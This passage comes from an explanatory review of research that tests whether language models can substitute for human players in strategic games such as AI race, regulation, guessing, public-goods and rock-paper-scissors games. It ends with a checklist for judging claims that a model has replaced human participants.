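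Chance also has a large effect. In 50 runs with Sonnet 4.6, the company called Orion Labs finished with anywhere from 7% to 81% of the market. When it had a critical accident in month seven, it never finished above 44%. The researchers reused each history of early accidents under all five conditions, so the 50 runs contain only ten different histories. They therefore provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would.

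The researchers also removed parts of the simulation one at a time. Without accidents, Orion Labs finished with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in matched runs with accidents. Removing the regulator, the funders or the news outlet had effects on market concentration that were small or changed direction between runs. The regulator in these runs was weak because its audits could not block a product and the companies' prompts had no section reporting its actions. The simulation therefore offers no evidence yet on whether regulation works.

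### Companies that come with a script

Each company's model receives a description based on the public image of a real lab. The names are fictional so that the model can't draw on a real company's reputation, but the descriptions still convey much of that reputation. Apex AI, based on Anthropic, is trying to show that "safety-first frontier labs can be commercially viable". Mirage AI, based on Meta, is known for making AI widely available and for spending heavily on equipment.

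The starting budgets also make Apex AI the more safety-focused company, since it begins with 30% of its budget on safety and Mirage AI with 10%. Each month the model adjusts these figures instead of choosing new ones. If Apex AI still spends more on safety at the end, the result could come from its description, its starting budget or the model's judgement. Dave and colleagues say that the descriptions contain no instructions about how to behave, but the personas in the two-action race show that a sentence about an executive's character can strongly affect play.

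The rule-based runs don't separate the effect of the companies' descriptions from that of their budgets. They ignore the descriptions when setting budgets but keep the different starting budgets, and the published comparison is about benchmark scores. A direct test would swap only the descriptions of Apex AI and Mirage AI, then only their budgets.

Another test shows that a model can easily repeat a story without acting on it consistently. In month 25, the researchers improved the abilities of OpenCore, a company patterned on DeepSeek, and added news that it had matched its leading rivals at about a tenth of the training cost. The companies repeated the phrase "efficiency over scale" from the news in their planning notes. In the first run, four of the five rivals raised their research share by 3 to 9 percentage points, which on its own would have looked like convincing evidence of how companies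 respond to a cheaper competitor. In three further runs, however, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4.

### Which simulations have human players to compare with

Only the two-action race run by Pham and colleagues has a matched human sample. Buscemi and colleagues compared their models with game theory, not with people. Dave and colleagues based some inputs on outside data. For example, they used the release dates of real models to set the three-month delay before private scores appear. They did not test any outcome against the behaviour of people or companies, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

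The regulation game would be easy to repeat with people. Volunteers could play the three roles for money, with the same payoff table and number of rounds (ten). This would show whether people react to conditional trust like GPT-4o, like Mistral Large or like neither.

The market simulation is harder to compare with human behaviour because its players represent whole organisations. A researcher could show company strategists one of the monthly reports the models receive and ask for the same three spending decisions. That would test individual judgement, but a company's budget also depends on its board, its investors and arguments between departments. Real companies' spending on safety would be a better comparison, but Dave and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot observe how companies divide their research effort.

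Role-play exercises are another source of data on human behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss exercises on AI races in a 2025 article in *Futures*. People in a role-play can negotiate, change their goals and try moves that the designers did not expect, so these exercises are closer to the market simulation than to a choice between Safe and Unsafe. But that freedom makes sessions hard to compare, and people would not be a matched sample for the models if their rules, information and incentives were different. A useful comparison would put people and models through the same exercise, with the same briefing and the same person or program deciding what each move achieves.

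A more cautious approach is to add one feature at a time to the two-action race. Inspections would be a natural start, because the 2019 model already included a chance that an Unsafe player loses its earnings for the round. In the five-round example at a 60% cap, one Unsafe move raised a player's expected earnings by almost 39 points, and the player would lose at most 2.4 points if caught, so even certain detection would hardly deter the move. If inspectors caught half of all Unsafe moves, the fine would have to be about 77 points to cancel the gain, assuming it applied even after a setback. Researchers can work out predictions like these before anyone plays, then give volunteers and language models the same new rule.

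## Deciding where a model can stand in for people

Fernández Domingos and Han needed 13 months to collect the human data for the race. A language model can play the same number of races much faster, but whether it can reasonably stand in for human participants depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Some uses need no human data, while others need so much that using a model would save little time.

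### Six uses, from least to most demanding

The table lists six uses of a stand-in. A treatment effect is the change in behaviour caused by changing one condition, such as the risk cap.

| Use | What a researcher needs to show first |
|---|---|
| Testing instructions and software | The program gives the right result in races with known outcomes |
| Predicting the direction of a treatment effect | The model got the direction right in many earlier experiments, including some where people's behaviour didn't change |
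| Predicting the size of the effect | The model's past errors were small compared with the differences that matter |
| Reproducing the spread of behaviour | Whole distributions match, not only averages, in samples of equal size |
| Reproducing how players react to each other | The model responds as people do, round by round, against the same opponents |
| Testing a policy | The model correctly predicted how people responded to similar changes in the rules |

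The order is a rough guide, because a model can succeed at a harder use and fail at an easier one. For example, a mixture of models might match the spread of human behaviour but respond to a new condition in the opposite direction from people.

The safest use of a model is to test an experiment's instructions and software. A researcher could ask the model to work through an example from the written instructions, then compare the model's answer with the program's. If they disagreed, the instructions, the program or the model would be wrong, and a person could find out which. In the human experiment, such a test might have caught the wrong average race length and the conflicting rules for a tied player's losses.

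Researchers would still need a trial with people, because a test with a language model would not have shown how many participants run out of time. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Anthis and colleagues for the view that simulations are easiest to defend when used for pilot studies and exploration, unless researchers have validated them against the relevant population.

### The risk cap as a test case

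The race has one treatment effect to check, which is the change in the Unsafe rate when the risk cap rises. The table gives this change in percentage points.

| Player | From 10% to 90% | From 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People | −7.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −46.1 | −18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −30.1 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −21.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | +2.2 | −0.6 |

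The human rates start at round two, while the models' rates cover whole races. If the models' first round were left out of a nine-round race, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would fall by 39 to 52 points between the lowest and highest caps, still far more than people's. GPT-5.4-nano's change of −1 point could become anything from −14 to +11, although such extremes are unlikely.

All three Gemini models get the direction of the larger change right, while the two OpenAI models show almost no change. A researcher without the human result couldn't tell which models to trust. A majority vote would give the right answer here, but the three models in the majority come from the same company and may share tendencies.

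None of the models has been shown to predict the size of the human effect, which has a rough 95% range of −1 to −14 points even before allowing for the pairing of players. Gemini 3 Flash's effect is well outside that range. With ten races per cap, the estimate for GPT-5.4-nano has a margin of error of at least ten points either way, so the model might match people or might not respond to the cap at all. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 115 races at each cap, or more if decisions in the same race are related.

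The second column shows a risk of using models to try out hypotheses. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A pilot with any of the three Gemini models would have supported the failed prediction, although the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

These results support using the models to test the program and suggest hypotheses. They don't justify trusting a model to predict the direction of an effect, because a coin toss would also be right half the time. A record across many effects would be more convincing. A coin would get nine or more out of ten right only about 1% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if a model did that well.

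### Direction and size in guessing games

Guessing games provide more effects to check. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone else guesses at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads towards 0, the Nash equilibrium.

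In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues recreated 16 scenarios from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers per scenario from each of five models. When the fraction was two-thirds, people had guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2.

People guessed higher when the fraction rose from one-half to two-thirds. The table shows how much the average guess changed, first with the original prompt and then with a paraphrase.

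| Player | Original prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| People | +9.7 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.5 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4o | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.8 | −3.2 |

With the original prompt, all five models shift in the same direction as people, but by less. The shifts for GPT-4o and Llama are small enough to be chance. With the paraphrase, both shift in the opposite direction from people, while GPT-4o mini comes close to the human effect. Researchers who each tried only one of the two wordings could have reached quite different conclusions about the same model.

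The models matched people better when the opponents changed. In two-player games, people at academic conferences guessed 14 points lower than first-year students. When the models were told that they belonged to the same group as their opponents, they also guessed 4 to 18 points lower for the conference audience than for the students.

The models did worse on two other effects. Students guessed about six points lower in groups of 18 than in pairs, but three of the five models guessed very slightly higher. Sadness had no clear effect on people, but four models guessed higher when their opponents were sad and one guessed lower. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, chance probably doesn't explain any of the five models' responses to sadness. A model can therefore predict an effect that people don't show, so its record should include experiments where people's behavior didn't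 change.

### The strongest result in favour

The most encouraging comparison, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) by Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, covers many games instead of one. It uses data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played one-round games in which each player chose to cooperate or defect. The payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while the other two payoffs varied to give 121 games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

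Three small language models played each game 20 times, without personas. The table compares their cooperation rates with people's across the 121 games. The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared difference.

| Predictor | Correlation with people | Typical error, percentage points | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 18 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 25 | 57% |
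| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 30 | 72% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | 31 | 50% |

People cooperated 48% of the time. Llama was better than the equilibrium at predicting which games would produce more cooperation, and some of its error is noise from having only 20 plays per game. This is good evidence that a language model can sometimes track how people's average behaviour changes with the payoffs.

The result took a good deal of tuning, however. Llama's choices looked almost random when it had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions until the answers seemed plausible, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used Qwen to discard replies with faulty logic. The pattern closely resembled the human one only after these changes. Because the researchers already had the human data, the match shows that a tuned procedure can reproduce the human pattern, but not that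 it would have predicted it.

The Nash equilibrium is also an easy rival to beat. The original experimenters had sorted their participants into five groups, four of which followed a simple rule:

- **Optimists** (20%) cooperate if defecting against a cooperator pays less than mutual cooperation.
- **Pessimists** (21%) cooperate if cooperating against a defector pays more than mutual defection.
- **Envious players** (30%) cooperate if they cannot end up with less than the other player.
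- **Trustful players** (17%) always cooperate.
- **Undefined players** (12%) choose at random.

This mixture gives an average cooperation rate of 46.8% across the 121 games, about one percentage point below the human figure. It should come close, because the experimenters derived it from the same people. But it takes almost no computation to run and anyone can see why it makes each prediction, so a language model would need to outperform it in new games to be worth using.

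Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had Llama play 320 games that the visitors had not played. They argue that Llama could not have memorised human results for these games because there were none, but this also means nobody can yet say whether its predictions are right. The researchers have preregistered a human experiment that would test Llama's predictions against the equilibrium, and it should also test the five-group mixture.

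### Matching the spread

Average cooperation in each game doesn't show whether individual players are consistent across games. The festival experimenters could find their five groups because each visitor played several games. Each of Llama's plays started from a fresh prompt, so its choices in different games can't be linked into individual players and sorted the same way.

Studies that measure variety usually find less of it in models than in people, as was true of most models in the race game. *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?* (2025), which Pham and colleagues cite, simulated laboratory markets. The models reproduced broad differences between markets where price expectations reinforce themselves and markets where they correct themselves, but their strategies varied less than people's.

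Teo used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the full distribution of people's contributions to a shared fund with those of Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. This distance is the largest gap between the share of people and the share of model players who contributed no more than a given amount. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size, so the two shares typically differed by at least 40 percentage points at some level of contribution.

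### Matching reactions

Some models respond to others much as people do in a single decision but get a repeated game wrong. Teo told each model how much the other three players would contribute on average, then asked for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the largest model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally.

Over ten rounds, however, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But telling it that the current round was the last almost never made it contribute less, whereas people usually do contribute less in the last round. Teo attributes this to the models recognising the type of game and applying a fixed depth of reasoning,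 without updating their beliefs as the game goes on.

Models can also apply people's rules of thumb more rigidly than people do, a finding Pham and colleagues cite from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025). In the race, people are about 15 percentage points more likely to play Unsafe after an opponent's Unsafe move than after a Safe one. For a player that always copied its opponent's last move, the chance would rise from 0% to 100%.

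This difference would grow during a race. Suppose an inspector prevents one Unsafe move in the first of nine rounds. If both players were strict copiers, this would prevent one more Unsafe move in each of the remaining eight rounds. If both were people, and the 15-point association were entirely causal, it would prevent only about 0.18 more in total. Copiers and people respond in the same direction, but a forecast based on copiers would overstate this further benefit more than fortyfold.

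Models also agreed less with people in the second round of the crisis simulations in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as groups of students in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in round one, but 16% to 33% in round two. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

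Models updating differently from people may explain only part of the fall in agreement from round one to round two. The wildfire exercise had the highest agreement and only one round, so it could raise only the round-one figures. There is also no measure of how often different groups of people playing the same role agree with each other. If a second group of students would have agreed with the first only 40% of the time, a model's 54% would look very good.

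### Testing a policy

One condition in Teo's study also resembled a policy test, because it let players pay a token to take three tokens from another player. When people could punish each other like this, their final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20. Among the models, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens at all six sizes. A researcher using these models to decide whether to allow punishment would have concluded that it slightly reduces people's contributions.

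The models are old and fairly small, so newer ones might do better. The program also counted any punishment decision it couldn't parse as no punishment. But the result shows that responding reasonably in the basic game doesn't guarantee that a model will respond reasonably to a new rule.

There are no human data from the race game on fines, inspections or safety agreements, so nobody can check a model's forecast of their effects. In the regulation game, GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways when users' trust depended on the regulator, which is another reason for caution. A model could still help find loopholes in a proposed rule, because a person can check each loophole against the rule itself.

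### Whether stronger models are closer to people

Better reasoning can bring a model's play closer to people's or take it further away, depending on how well people play. Both happen in the guessing games. The table gives the average distance between each model's mean guess and the human mean, across the six scenarios with a published human mean.

| Model | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
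| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 23.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 13.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 7.7 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4 |

The smallest Llama models mostly guess higher than people. The 70-billion-parameter model still guesses higher in five of the six scenarios, while the 405-billion-parameter model guesses lower in five. As the models get larger, their guesses pass the human average and move towards the equilibrium. The models closest to people may therefore be close because they reason to a similar depth, not because they reason in the same way. Among the five models in the main comparison, the two GPT-4o models are the oldest and the closest to people.

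Models also differed from people at rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared four models with 411 people in 300-round games against 15 simple programs, whose patterns a player could learn to exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

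Wang and colleagues then had an AI system write short programs that predicted each player's next move. For people, the program that best balanced accuracy and simplicity tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The best programs for the Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked longer patterns. The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose. They note that the human program describes average play, so expert players might look more like the stronger models.

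Stronger models can behave more like people on other measures. In Teo's study, only the largest model responded to others' contributions as strongly as people do. In the race, however, good play differs from human play at the higher caps. A model that gets better at the game should move away from the human rate at those caps, as Claude Opus 5 does, so a newer model is not automatically a better stand-in.

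### Mixing models and settings

One way to reflect the differences between people is to use a mix of simulated players. Teo pooled models with different sizes and settings, which raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

However, if the groups in a mixture each use one setting and play separately, the mixture's average trend must lie between the trends of those groups. The steepest fall in contributions for any of Teo's settings was 0.63 tokens per round, so no weighting of them would reach the human fall of 0.91. Mixed groups might do better because their members would react to one another, but researchers would have to test that.

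When the members do cover the human range, it can be too easy to find a match. Suppose a population for the race is 85% GPT-5.4-nano and 15% Gemini 3 Flash, with each model playing against copies of itself:

| Risk cap | People | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 56.3% |

The mixture closely matches the human rates, including the lack of any clear fall between the two higher caps, but its weights were chosen after looking at those rates. Much of the match also depends on a dip in GPT-5.4-nano's rate at the 60% cap that could easily be due to chance. To test the mixture, researchers could fix the weights, predict the Unsafe rate at a new cap, such as 30%, and then recruit people to play at that cap.

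Mixtures of personas need the same test. The mix in *General Social Agents* comes closest to passing it, since it also worked in new games. But that doesn't show a mix would work in a race with a large prize and a risk that builds up over time.

### Training and calibrating on human choices

Another remedy is to train a model on what people did. Pham and colleagues, citing Cao and colleagues (2025), report that models specialised for predicting survey answers still predict poorly on questions outside their training data. The programs in the rock-paper-scissors study are an alternative to training a language model. A person can read them, and they predicted human moves better than a standard model from behavioural game theory and about as well as a neural network. Wang and colleagues tested them on games not used in the fitting, but only on rock-paper-scissors.

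A researcher could use the race data to train a model on two risk caps and test it on the third. But the model would have to beat simple guesses, and the guess that people behave the same at 60% as at 90% is wrong by only 0.6 percentage points. With three caps and such small differences in behavior between them, the existing data could hardly show that training had helped.

A small human sample can also correct a model's predictions. The researcher needs a prediction for each participant and for each member of a much larger group of similar people. If the average prediction is higher for the participants than for the larger group, the sample probably contains too many people inclined to play Unsafe, and the researcher lowers the human average accordingly. A constant error in the predictions cancels out because it affects both average predictions equally.

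How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the predictions and what individuals do. With the best-sized adjustment and a very large number of predictions, n participants give as much information as:

n ÷ (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.8, 100 participants would be worth 278. But in the large study of digital twins, the correlation between a twin and its original was only about 0.2, which would make 100 participants worth 104. The method is safe because the estimate still relies on human data, but at a correlation that low it saves almost no participants. It also requires people to play under the condition being studied, so it cannot predict the effect of a rule that nobody has tried.

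A cruder correction is to scale the model's effect down to match people's. Multiplying Gemini 3 Flash's changes by 0.165 gives it the same total drop as people from the 10% cap to the 90% cap. The scaled prediction is a drop of 4.6 points from 10% to 60% and another 3.0 from 60% to 90%, whereas people's rate fell by 8.2 points and then rose by 0.6. The human estimates are too uncertain to rule out the scaled pattern, but they provide no reason to prefer it.

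### A checklist for replacement claims

These questions apply to any claim that a language model has replaced human participants:

- **Which use?** Check whether the evidence covers what the researchers used the model for. A matching average doesn't support a claim about spread, reactions or policy.
- **Which came first?** The researchers should have fixed the model, prompt, filters and any weights before seeing the human results.
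- **Was it the same task?** People and the model need the same rules and information, and the model should pass a comprehension audit.
- **Were the conditions new?** Look for correct predictions in games or conditions that played no part in the tuning, including some where people's behaviour didn't change.
- **What did it beat?** Useful rivals include a simple rule, the result from the most similar human experiment, and a second group of people.
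- **How stable is it?** The result should survive a paraphrase, a different order of options and enough independent races to rule out chance.
- **Which people?** Matching online volunteers who are playing for £2 does not make a model a stand-in for the executives of an AI company.
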